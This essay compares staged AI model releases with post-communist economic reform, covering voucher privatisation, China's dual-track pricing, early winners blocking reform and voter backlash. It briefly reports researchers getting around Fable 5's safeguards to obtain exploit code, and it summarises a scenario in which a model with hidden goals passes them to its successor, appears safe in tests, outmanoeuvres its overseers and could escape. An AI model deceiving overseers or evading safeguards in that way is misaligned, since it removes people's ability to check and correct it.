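Russia's reformers wanted privatisation to be irreversible. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the state's privatisation agency, feared that a later government would take the factories back. From October 1992 every citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Managers and workers could together buy 51% of their own firm at a price based on old book values, and most large firms chose this option. By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, the state had privatised about 15,000 medium and large firms.

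The design made reversal harder. Vouchers gave millions of people something to lose. Cheap shares won over managers and workers, who could otherwise have obstructed the sale. And because people could sell both vouchers and shares, a government that wanted a factory back would soon have to take it from somebody who had paid for it.

The defence of this policy is that a slower one might never have been finished. In the numerical example, opponents who stop a good release after its first step do the same damage as a mistaken withdrawal, so a sudden release is better if the chance of their stopping it is above 17%. Reformers in 1992 had reason to think the chance was higher. Parliament forced Gaidar out that December, and three years later the Communists won more seats than any other party. By then, taking back thousands of firms would have been extremely difficult, and no later government restored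 central planning.

Roland objects that making reforms difficult to reverse protects bad reforms as well as good ones. In the example, if the loss from withdrawing a capability after full release rises from 80 to 200, the value of a sudden release falls from 46 to 10.

The reform was also less permanent than it looked. Privatisation had made it very hard to return to central planning, but individual owners could still lose their assets to the state. In December 2004 the Russian state forced the sale of the main production unit of Yukos, an oil company it had privatised nine years earlier, and the unit ended up with state-owned Rosneft.

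Gradual reform can become permanent too. Dewatripont and Roland argue that investors may gain less by waiting when a reform is gradual, and so invest sooner. In an earlier version of the paper (1993), they also argue that this investment can make the reform harder to reverse. A reform that becomes hard to reverse in this way has at least attracted investment, whereas a voucher programme can become irreversible before anyone knows whether it works.

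### How likely a reversal has to be

Merlevede and Schoors estimated how large the risk of reversal must be before gradual reform is better. They used data from 25 transition countries to measure how reform, growth and foreign investment affected one another. New reforms reduced growth at first, past reforms raised it, and reversals reduced it, especially in countries that had already reformed a lot. They then simulated an average country moving from a planned economy to a market economy in either four or nine years.

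Compounding their average growth rates gives output in the fifth year as a share of its level before the reforms.

| | Big bang | Gradual reform |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 74% | 72% |
| Reversal in the third year | 49% | 66% |

If all goes well, the big bang is slightly ahead by then and its lead grows later, but if the government reverses course, the big bang is far behind. A government that cares about total output over the whole transition should prefer gradual reform if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above a threshold of 26% to 31%, depending on the year of the reversal. If it cares only about output at the end, the threshold is 41% to 52%.

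Merlevede and Schoors point out that 12 of the 25 countries, or 48%, reversed some reforms. This figure is weaker evidence for gradual reform than it seems, because it includes any country whose reform score fell at all. In the simulation, the reversal takes the fast reformer's score from about 3.3 down to 2, on a scale that ends at 4.3, while the slow reformer's falls only from about 2.2 to 2. Reversals as large as the fast reformer's presumably happened in fewer than 48% of the countries.

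The simulation also assumes that a reversal is equally likely at either speed. Chubais would have replied that speed makes a reversal less likely, while a critic could say that the pain of a big bang makes voters more likely to demand a reversal. The result is therefore good evidence that a reversal costs more after a big bang, but weaker evidence about which policy a government should have chosen.

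### Experiments that China withdrew

China's government withdrew some of its market experiments, and some withdrawals were much more disruptive than others. In December 1992 the Shanghai stock exchange began trading government bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bonds later at a price fixed now. In the last minutes of a trading day in February 1995, a large brokerage on the losing side of a bet sold far more contracts than it could cover, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Regulators suspended the futures market in May.

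Chinese regulators could ban bond futures without disturbing the wider economy, because the market was less than three years old and few ordinary firms depended on it. But they did not allow bond futures again until 2013. Reversing a release can be a serious mistake, even when it is easy to do, if nobody has a reason to look at the experiment again.

A plan to free most prices was harder to take back, although the government never carried it out. When state media announced the plan in August 1988, shoppers rushed to buy goods and savers queued to empty their bank accounts. The leadership backed down within about two weeks, but it could not undo these reactions. The panic had already added to inflation, and a long squeeze on credit and investment followed. Similarly, an AI developer could announce a powerful model and later shelve it, but students might already have changed courses in response.

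### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States tested whether an AI release could be undone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

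The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The tested models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order addressed to Anthropic could not affect.

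The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

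A developer can technically withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours and restore it just as easily. This had already happened on a smaller scale in 2023, when an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The withdrawal of Fable 5 also caused most customers relatively little disruption, because they had used the model for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

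But switching off a model does not erase the answers people already have. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw or collect training material for another model still had the results.

The episode also shows how easily a false alarm can happen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and most of the public evidence comes from the company. But officials published no technical case for the order and lifted it after a fairly small change to the safeguards, so a false alarm seems the most likely explanation.

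The government's process made a mistake more likely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Commerce Department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

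A staged release needs somebody who can stop it quickly and who is right most of the time. A single department can stop a release very quickly by writing a letter. In the numerical example, a staged release loses its advantage if more than 17% of good releases are stopped by mistake. A short suspension that a developer can appeal does much less harm than the permanent withdrawal in the example, so a staged release could keep its advantage despite more mistakes if the government corrected them promptly.

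### Dependence on a released model

Withdrawing a model becomes harder as people come to depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained, including some who had grown attached to the way GPT-4o talked to them. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users still protested, although by the company's account only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

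OpenAI could switch off the old model and had a newer one to replace it, but it still reversed its first withdrawal. A company that withdrew a model for safety reasons, with nothing as good to replace it, would probably face much stronger resistance. OpenAI's second attempt was easier because it waited until most users had switched models, but a developer can't wait six months if the model is dangerous.

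Firms can become more dependent on a model than individuals can. A developer may be able to withdraw a model in an afternoon, but a company that has dismissed its translators and connected the model to its records can't return to its old way of working that quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

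A longer first stage reveals more slow harms, but it also gives people time to reorganise their work around the model, which raises the cost of withdrawing it. In the example, releasing in steps is no longer worthwhile if the cost of withdrawal after the first step rises from 15 to more than 57. A developer can limit this rise by asking early users to keep their old staff and systems during the trial, much as China kept planned deliveries going alongside the market.

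### Published weights

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove others, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, but a developer can't do that to downloaded copies, and users can retrain those copies to remove their safeguards.

Some users see this permanence as an advantage. A firm running a downloaded model on its own computers would not have lost it on 12 June, whatever the US government decided. Chubais defended privatisation in a similar way, as protection against a future government. Roland's objection applies here too, because permanence also makes a dangerous model hard to withdraw.

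How much an irreversible release matters depends on what is already available. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, publishing a weaker general model added little that people could not already download. Publishing the weights of a model much better at hacking than any earlier model would add a great deal, and the developer could not withdraw them.

The case for a limited first step is therefore strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. The obvious first step is to offer the model on the developer's own servers and watch how people use it, but this reveals little about the main danger, because users of a hosted model can't freely retrain it or remove its safeguards.

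OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models differently before it published their weights in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. The retrained model stayed below the "High" level in the company's safety framework, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This was a better test than a hosted trial, but the researchers could use only the training methods of 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can apply better methods later.

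## Restricted access and the groups that profit from it

A staged release can also stall, because people who benefit from restricted access have a reason to keep everyone else out and may have the influence to do it. Advocates of fast economic reform feared this problem, and Russia's transition provided good evidence for it.

### How half a reform can reduce output

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992) modelled a reform like the one that began in the Soviet Union in 1988. Producers could sell to private firms at any agreed price, but to state firms only at the official price. Private firms could therefore outbid state firms for materials that the state firms would have put to better use.

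Suppose a state sawmill has 10 tonnes of timber, and the official price is 100 roubles a tonne. A state factory would get 300 roubles of value from each tonne by building railway wagons, while a cooperative would get 150 by building garden sheds. The factory can't bid above the official price, but the cooperative can offer 110, so the sawmill sells it all the timber. If the factory could bid too, it would offer about 160 and get the timber. The table shows the value in roubles that each side ends up with.

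| Rule | Sawmill | State factory | Cooperative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill must supply the factory | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Only the cooperative can bid | 1,100 | 0 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Both can bid | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 3,000 |

Partial reform halves the value of the timber, and completing the reform restores it. The sawmill and the cooperative both gain from partial reform, but they would disagree about completing it, because the sawmill would earn still more if everyone could bid, while the cooperative would lose its whole profit. The main concern is groups like the cooperative, whose profit depends on keeping others out.

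Murphy and colleagues use the model to explain why partial reform failed in Russia but worked in China. In the example, if the government can make the sawmill supply the factory first, the government loses nothing by letting the sawmill sell any extra timber to the cooperative. The Soviet government tried and failed to regain that control by policing deliveries more strictly and banning some cooperatives from trading.

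### Hellman's early winners

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the greater threat to reform came from people who had already done very well, rather than from losers such as unemployed workers and pensioners. In the early 1990s, most experts on the politics of reform had expected the losers to oppose it, and had advised governments to shield reformers from voters until the benefits arrived.

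People who lost out from the reforms voted against reformers but rarely stopped the reforms. Voters replaced reform governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, yet the World Bank's liberalisation scores for those six fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly. Countries that reformed further also changed leaders more often, between three and four times on average by the end of 1995, compared with at most once in the countries that had reformed least.

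A half-reformed economy let some people make extraordinary profits. If the government had freed foreign trade but not domestic energy prices, a manager could buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. A firm could also take a cheap state loan meant for production and lend the money out at a high rate.

Further reform would close these gaps. In Hellman's model, the winners support reform until their income peaks, then oppose further steps. He describes bankers who resisted efforts to stop inflation, local officials who kept competitors out of their regions, and managers-turned-owners who prevented effective supervision of their firms.

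To test the idea, Hellman grouped the post-communist countries by how far they had liberalised, leaving out those at war. The table shows inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income.

| Extent of reform | Rise in the Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP, 1989 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
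| Slow | 30% | 28% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures. Their reforms were also the most uneven, judged by how much progress varied across nine areas such as privatisation, banking and competition policy.

These figures show that half-reformed countries had more concentrated gains and deeper slumps, but not that the winners blocked further reform. Hellman relies on examples and two indirect measures to support that second claim. Reform had gone further in countries with more political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and in those with broader coalition governments (0.72). He infers that winners find it harder to block reform when the losers have political influence. But the advanced reformers were all Central European countries that hoped to join the European Union, which could explain both their politics and their reforms. Hellman also cites a study that, after controlling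 for other causes, found no direct link between the extent of reform and the fall in output.

How evenly a government reforms is also separate from how fast it reforms. A government can move slowly but evenly, and a big bang reform still goes through an uneven stage. Russia freed most of its prices at once, yet its Gini coefficient doubled and the richest fifth of Russians increased their share of national income by 20 percentage points.

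### Profiteers in China and insiders in Russia

Under China's dual-track pricing, the same goods had a low planned price and a higher market price, so officials could make money by taking steel out of the plan and selling it on the market. Li (2003), in *Measuring Corruption under China's Dual-Track System*, explains how they hid this. In his example, a supply bureau buys 80 tonnes of steel at the planned price but sends only 40 to the bicycle factory that needs it. It sells the rest to "briefcase companies", firms with little more than business cards and a company seal, which resell the steel to one another. Each adds a small, lawful fee until the steel reaches the market price, which the bicycle factory then pays. Anyone auditing the bureau or a single trader would find nothing wrong. In one real case, a shipment of steel plate rose from 1,750 to 4,600 yuan a tonne after 129 sales on paper.

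Li measured the fraud by comparing what producers delivered to the plan with what users received from it. He estimated that about a third of planned industrial output went missing between 1987 and 1989, and that the profits came to roughly 10% of GDP. The profit estimate is rough, and because Li counts all missing output as diverted, errors in the survey data could raise or lower both estimates. Even half the estimated profits would have been an enormous sum. Officials could have made 12.4 million yuan by diverting everything an average firm in the survey sold to the plan in 1989, when a senior official's salary rarely exceeded 10,000 yuan.

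The dual track was much more painful than it looked on paper, because many firms never received the cheap supplies it promised them. But the bicycle factory could at least buy the missing steel on the market, an option the state factory in the timber example did not have. Diversion in China probably transferred more money than it destroyed, although *Corruption and Resource Allocation Under China's Dual Track System*, a related study of 769 state firms, found that it also distorted where materials went.

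The profiteers could not keep the two prices apart for long. China abolished most planned prices in the early 1990s. A credit squeeze after 1988 had brought many market prices down towards the planned ones, which left less profit to defend, and the Communist Party was strong enough to overrule the officials who still benefited. A crackdown on the traders had achieved much less. It cut the number of registered companies of all kinds from about 329,000 to 173,000 in 1986, but the number rose to 477,000 by the end of the decade.

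In Russia the early winners were more powerful than the state. Banks that had grown rich on high inflation and cheap official credit lent money to the government in 1995 and received shares in some of the largest companies as security. The banks ran the auctions themselves. Menatep, the bank that organised the auction for the oil company Yukos, excluded a rival group's bid, and a company linked to Menatep won. These bankers wanted privatisation to continue as long as they could decide who got the assets, so it is not always a good sign when the winners of one stage support the next.

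### When a half-finished reform keeps moving

Whether Roland is right that a half-reformed economy should be too unstable to get stuck depends on who decides, as some invented numbers show.

| | Insiders' income | Everyone else's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Half reformed | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Fully reformed | 5 | 115 | 120 |

Everyone else would gain 55 by finishing the reform, and the insiders would lose 15. If the majority decides, the reform goes ahead, and the majority could fully compensate the insiders and still gain 40. But if the insiders have a veto and don't trust a promise of compensation, the economy stays at 80.

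Roland also replies that the order of reforms determines who benefits first. Advocates of rapid privatisation wanted to create new owners who would lobby against a return to communism. Roland's school preferred to rely on small businesses and a growing middle class. China began by letting families farm for themselves, which created hundreds of millions of winners, few of whom had reason to stop the government from freeing industry next. Russia's reforms created a much smaller group of very rich winners.

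A first stage is therefore most likely to become a trap if its winners are few, profit from other people's exclusion, and can block the next stage.

### Who gains from restricted access to AI

The developer gains most from using its model for research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that as AI gets better at a company's own engineering work, the company has less reason to sell competitors the same tools. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes researchers about 9% more productive. A four-month lead is about 4.7 points, so as a rough estimate, the developer's researchers would be about 50% more productive (1.09 to the power of 4.7) than people who have only the best public model. The advantage over other leading laboratories is smaller, because they have unreleased models too.

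A developer that restricts access also loses sales, and so far that loss seems to have mattered more than the gains from restriction. Anthropic hired and reassigned people to finish the safeguards that let it release Fable 5, and OpenAI complained when the government made it limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Both behaved like the sawmill, which earns more when everyone can buy. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and its new shareholders will expect revenue.

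This could change if AI takes over most AI research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing alarm over a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's development, followed by similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. A developer whose model can build a much better successor may value a few months of exclusive use more than a few months of sales.

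Chosen partners are more like the cooperative. A security company with early access can find flaws that its competitors can't, and it loses that advantage at general release. There is no public sign that the partners in Project Glasswing tried to delay general release. With several hundred organisations in the programme, each had less to gain from keeping others out, and most were repairing their own software rather than selling the results. The risk of partners seeking a delay would be greater in a programme with only five, all in the same industry.

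A government that approves customers gains influence because it sees new capabilities early and can reward friendly companies or make critical ones wait. Officials who allocate access to a scarce model are in a similar position to those who allocated cheap Chinese steel, although nobody has shown that any American official has abused that position. Access would be harder than steel to divert without leaving a trace, because the developer's servers record each request. A developer could compare each partner's intended use of the model with its actual use, as Li did for steel.

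Experience with reform suggests some precautions. The developer can admit many partners, including competitors of the first ones, and set an end date for the restricted stage, extending it only if it publishes a reason. The 2026 executive order sets no limit on the partners' stage, when an interest in delay is most likely to grow. Hellman's remedy was to give the losers a say, which for AI could mean letting excluded companies, hospitals or universities challenge an extension.

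### The argument against a wide internal-public gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a more fundamental objection, which applies even if no partner lobbies for delay. A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, it may pass them on to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may rely on AI for most of its research and be unable to correct the problem. The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a model with hidden goals builds a superintelligence within months. The company and the government come to defer to the superintelligence long before it harms the public.

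According to the post, a company probably could not just refuse to release such a system. The AI might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competitors would be pressing ahead, and the system would be extremely useful. It could also escape, or thieves could steal and release it.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't reduce any of these dangers, and according to the post it adds another. The wider the gap between internal and public models, the more power the few people with access have over everyone else. If they tried to seize control of a government or an economy, nobody outside the group would have comparable tools. Outside researchers would also have to study safety on weaker systems.

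This is a strong argument that tests before public release come too late to control internal use. It is a weaker argument for releasing models sooner, because a company can still use a model to build its successor after releasing it. Release reduces the danger only if outsiders respond, either by restraining the company or by using the model to keep up with it. They may not need access to the model to restrain the company. The White House acted on Mythos Preview after only an announcement, so requiring companies to disclose internal models might achieve part of the post's goal without giving everyone the capability.

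The post concedes that delay probably reduces short-term misuse of models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. According to the post, Mythos Preview was well below this level, and Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Over one to five years, the effect of delay is less clear, because wide release also helps defenders learn. The effect may also depend on the type of danger. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but a developer can block dangerous biology questions with less harm to defenders than blocking hacking questions would cause.

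The post also acknowledges that public models speed up rivals' research, which it calls "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. It suggests blocking the use of public models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But the developer would then keep its advantage in the research that decides who leads, which is the part of the gap the post presents as most worrying.

Defenders of restricted access reply that a gap can help if the right people use it. Delaney and Acharya want security firms to use it as an adaptation buffer, but they also warn that policymakers know little about internal models. They therefore want companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, and government testers to examine models earlier in development. Their position is compatible with much of the post's argument, since under both, outsiders would examine a model while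 the company is using it privately rather than just before its release.

### Making developers wait before using their own models

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with what AI could do.

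In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company, as well as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much stronger than its predecessor to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would take the lead.

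*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait. The company also delayed some of its training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The wait would cost a developer less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes them *r* times as productive, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

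*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

If each point on Epoch AI's index makes researchers 9% more productive, a model five points stronger would make them about 1.5 times as productive. The proposed wait would then delay their work by roughly three to four and a half weeks, and Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about five days. If a model made researchers ten times as productive, the proposed wait would delay their work by 54 to 81 days. The rule would therefore delay research only a little while AI is just a helpful assistant, and much more when AI does most of the research, which is when the rule's supporters think the time will matter most.

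It would also narrow the gap that *Beware delaying public deployment* describes. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. If the company had waited 60 to 90 days before using the model to build its successor, and the release date had stayed the same, it would have had only 15 to 45 days of such use before the release. In a footnote, the post favors a stricter rule for models that can do nearly all AI research, under which the public should get them before the developer uses them for any research. That would remove the head start, but people outside the company would be the first to find out what the model does under heavy use.

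David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to shape the law for their own benefit. Other critics share his suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that block new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, are more inclined to believe the companies, and describe the builders as people who don't trust themselves or one another in an unregulated race.

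The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Requiring audits and resident evaluators would burden small companies more than large ones, unless the law exempts small developers. A power to block training could keep challengers from ever catching up. The waiting period, however, most hurts the company with the strongest unreleased model, and competitors can use those weeks to get closer. If Anthropic is in the lead, the rule it is asking for would hurt it more than its rivals, at least for as long as its lead lasts.

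Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried. He reports that Sacks preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of approvals. Liability gives officials no scarce permits to hand out. But *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that it could make companies release models later without limiting internal use, because a model that stays inside the company rarely harms outsiders directly. That would widen the gap that Amodei's speed limit is meant to narrow.

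The speed limit would be hard to enforce without measures that invite accusations of capture. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its engineers have started using that model to write the next one's training code. A credible waiting period therefore needs evaluators inside the company, and a way to keep the largest companies from choosing those evaluators.

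## Political backlash against fast and slow change

Voters can also stop a change halfway, even when no small group can block it. Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, compares how fast and slow reformers try to prevent this. A reform faces two political constraints. The government must get people to accept it before anyone has seen the results (the ex ante constraint), and then keep it in place once people know whether they have gained or lost (the ex post constraint).

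### Reforms that pass only one hurdle

A reform can fail the ex ante constraint even though most people would gain from it. Suppose a country has 100 voters, and 40 of them know that a reform will bring them 5 each. Among the other 60, 20 will also gain 5 and 40 will lose 4, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 expects to lose 1 on average, because (20 × 5 − 40 × 4) / 60 = −1, so they vote against the reform and it fails by 60 votes to 40. If the government had imposed it anyway, 60 people would later have voted to keep it. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described this bias towards the status quo in 1991.

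A reform can also pass easily and then lose its support. Suppose instead that 45 of the 100 voters will gain 10 and 55 will lose 5, but nobody knows which group they will be in. Each voter's expected gain is 1.75, so everyone votes yes. Once voters learn whether they gained or lost, a majority of 55 wants to undo the reform.

| What voters know | Votes for the reform beforehand | Votes for keeping it afterwards |
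|---|---|---|
| 40 know they will gain, 60 are unsure | 40 | 60 |
| All 100 are unsure | 100 | 45 |

Advocates of the big bang had an answer to both problems. The fall of a regime opens a "window of opportunity", when the old regime's defenders are in disgrace, people trust the new government, and nobody has yet lost a job through reform. Balcerowicz called this a time of "extraordinary politics". A government that acts quickly can pass reforms that voters would reject a year later, and it can make them expensive to undo. In the second example, if a reversal would cost every voter 6, the 55 losers would rather accept their loss of 5.

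The opportunity for reform may pass even if nobody organises against it. In the model in Rodrik's *The Dynamics of Political Support for Reform in Economies in Transition*, workers in state firms may prefer shock therapy at first, but they always want to slow it down later, because their chance of finding a better-paid private job falls as the transition proceeds. Fidrmuc's *Unemployment and the dynamics of political support for economic reforms* (1999) adapts the model and finds that the unemployed change their minds in the same way, while workers in private firms favour rapid reform throughout.

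Gradualists instead put popular reforms first, to win support for the next step. This takes time, which opponents can also use.

If the big-bang argument is right, voters will often vote out fast reformers, but too late to undo their work. If the gradualists are right, fast reformers risk losing both office and the reforms, while governments that reform in well-chosen steps should keep more of their support.

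### Reformers lost elections, but most reforms survived

| Election | Earlier reforms | Result | What happened to the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, September 1993 | Fast | Ex-communists and their allies won 303 of 460 seats | Continued, with slower privatisation |
| Russia, December 1993 | Fast, partly reversed | Nationalists won 22.9% of the party vote, Gaidar's party 15.5% | Voucher privatisation continued |
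| Hungary, May 1994 | Gradual | Ex-communists won 209 of 386 seats | Continued, and sped up from 1995 |
| Russia, December 1995 | Fast, partly reversed | Communists won 157 of 450 seats | No return to central planning |
| Czech Republic, 1996 | Fast | Reform government stayed in office | Continued |

In Russia, public opinion changed quickly. In a referendum in April 1993, 16 months after Gaidar freed prices, a little over half of those who voted approved of President Boris Yeltsin's economic and social policies. In the December election, the party of the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky came first in the party vote. But reform was only one of the issues by then. In October Yeltsin had ended a violent conflict with parliament by shelling its building, and turnout in December was only 54%. Within two years, the vote share of Zhirinovsky's party halved, while the Communists' share rose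 to 22%.

Much of the former communists' victory in Poland came from the electoral system rather than a revolt against shock therapy. They raised their share of the vote from 12% to 20%, and their ally, a peasants' party, won 15%. Together they won two thirds of the seats with 36% of the vote, because the right had split into small parties, many of which fell below the new threshold for entering parliament. By then the economy had been growing for more than a year. Four years later the former communists increased their share again, to 27%, but lost power to a more united right, and Balcerowicz returned as finance minister.

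Hungary is a difficult case for gradualists because it had loosened its economy step by step since 1968, yet its first elected government suffered a heavier defeat than Poland's reformers. Its leading party dropped from 164 seats to 38, while the ex-communist Socialists, who had campaigned on more social harmony and attention to the poor, rose from 33 to 209. In March 1995 the Socialist finance minister, Lajos Bokros, devalued the currency and cut welfare benefits. The government later sold banks and energy companies to foreign investors, and voters removed the Socialists in 1998.

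Voters can also rebel when reform is too slow, as they did in Bulgaria. The ex-communists won a majority there in December 1994, delayed privatisation and let banks keep lending to loss-making firms. Many banks failed in 1996. Crowds besieged parliament in January 1997, and prices more than tripled in February alone. The government agreed to an early election, which the reformers won easily.

These elections support the big-bang argument on one point, since the reforms were rarely reversed when the governments behind them lost office. But Hungary's gradual reforms survived a change of government as well as Poland's fast ones did, so speed alone cannot explain why reforms lasted. All three Central European countries in the table wanted to join the European Union, as did the ex-communists who won power in Poland and Hungary. The parties in those two countries also disagreed less about the market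 than their names suggested.

### Unemployment mattered more than growth

Voters who lost from reform tended to vote against it. In eight parliamentary elections in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, private entrepreneurs, white-collar workers and graduates supported reform, while the unemployed, pensioners, and industrial and farm workers opposed it (Fidrmuc 2000). In another article on the four countries, Fidrmuc (2000) found that a party's association with reform explained where it got its votes better than incumbency did. Incumbency mattered only for how many votes a party gained or lost between elections.

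Joshua Tucker's *Regional Economic Voting* adds Russia and covers 20 elections. Parties linked to the old regime did better in regions with weak economies, and parties linked to the new regime did better where the economy was strong, largely regardless of who governed. A reformist party could therefore lose votes in a depressed region even while in opposition.

*The political economy of reforms* (Kim and Pirttilä, 2003) tested both hurdles with surveys from 14 countries between 1990 and 1997. Each year, the surveys asked roughly 1,000 people per country whether a market economy was right or wrong for their country's future. Kim and Pirttilä measured support as the percentage who answered "right" minus the percentage who answered "wrong". Higher unemployment, inflation and inequality all reduced support, while economic growth made little difference.

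They also estimated how much public support affected policy. Income inequality in the more equal countries, such as Poland and Hungary, was 12.2 points lower on the Gini scale (from 0 to 100) than in the less equal ones, such as Russia and Bulgaria. According to their estimates, a country that closed this gap would raise support for the market by

12.2 × (0.90 + 0.97) ≈ 23 points,

where the two numbers in brackets are the effects of this year's and last year's inequality. That would in turn raise its score on the World Bank's reform index, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.10. Growth would be about 0.8 percentage points a year higher. The effect on policy is small for such a large change in opinion, which fits the behaviour of the ex-communist governments in Poland and Hungary.

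To measure the ex ante constraint, Kim and Pirttilä used survey answers about whether households expected their finances to improve or worsen over the next 12 months. They conclude that both constraints slowed reform. This is a limited test of the ex ante constraint, because the surveys began after several of these countries had started to reform. Poland, for example, had already decided on a big bang by 1990.

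The link between unemployment and votes may partly reflect older differences between places. *Did Political Constraints Bind during Transition?*, by Doyle and Walsh, examined five Czech elections in 76 districts. In June 1990, before the main reforms, unemployment was below 2% in every district, so it could hardly have decided the vote. Yet districts already differed in their support for reform parties, and these differences lasted, with a correlation of 0.6 between a district's vote for those parties in 1990 and in 2002. A district's unemployment in 2002 was also a good guide to how it had voted in 1990.

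Doyle and Walsh conclude that people could tell from their local factories and skills whether reform would help them. If so, a government can't rely on uncertainty to get voters to accept a painful reform, because many of the losers will expect to lose. But people's own experience began to matter later. *Anatomy of Voting Behaviour and Attitudes During Postcommunist Transition* found in Czech surveys from 1990 to 1998 that age, education and ideology shaped political preferences throughout, while income and unemployment did so only in the later years.

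Not every study found a backlash. Kim and Pirttilä cite Andrew Warner's work on the 1995 Russian election, which found that progress with reform increased a region's support for reformist parties. The Communists still came first nationally, which is compatible with Warner's finding if the regions that had reformed least were the angriest.

Over a longer period, people's judgement depended on how governments reformed as well as how much. *Did growth and reforms increase citizens' support for the transition?* (Golinelli and Rovelli, 2013) combined about 80,000 interviews from 14 countries between 1991 and 2004. When the economy was growing, people liked more extensive reforms but disliked unbalanced ones, in which some areas lagged behind others. They also disliked reforms that came with higher unemployment. Differences in the rule of law and corruption largely explained why people in different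 countries saw the present and the future differently.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the speed of change, but they suggest that a government can't count on economic growth to keep voters' support if unemployment and inequality also rise. AI could increase all three at once.

### What people wanted done about privatisation

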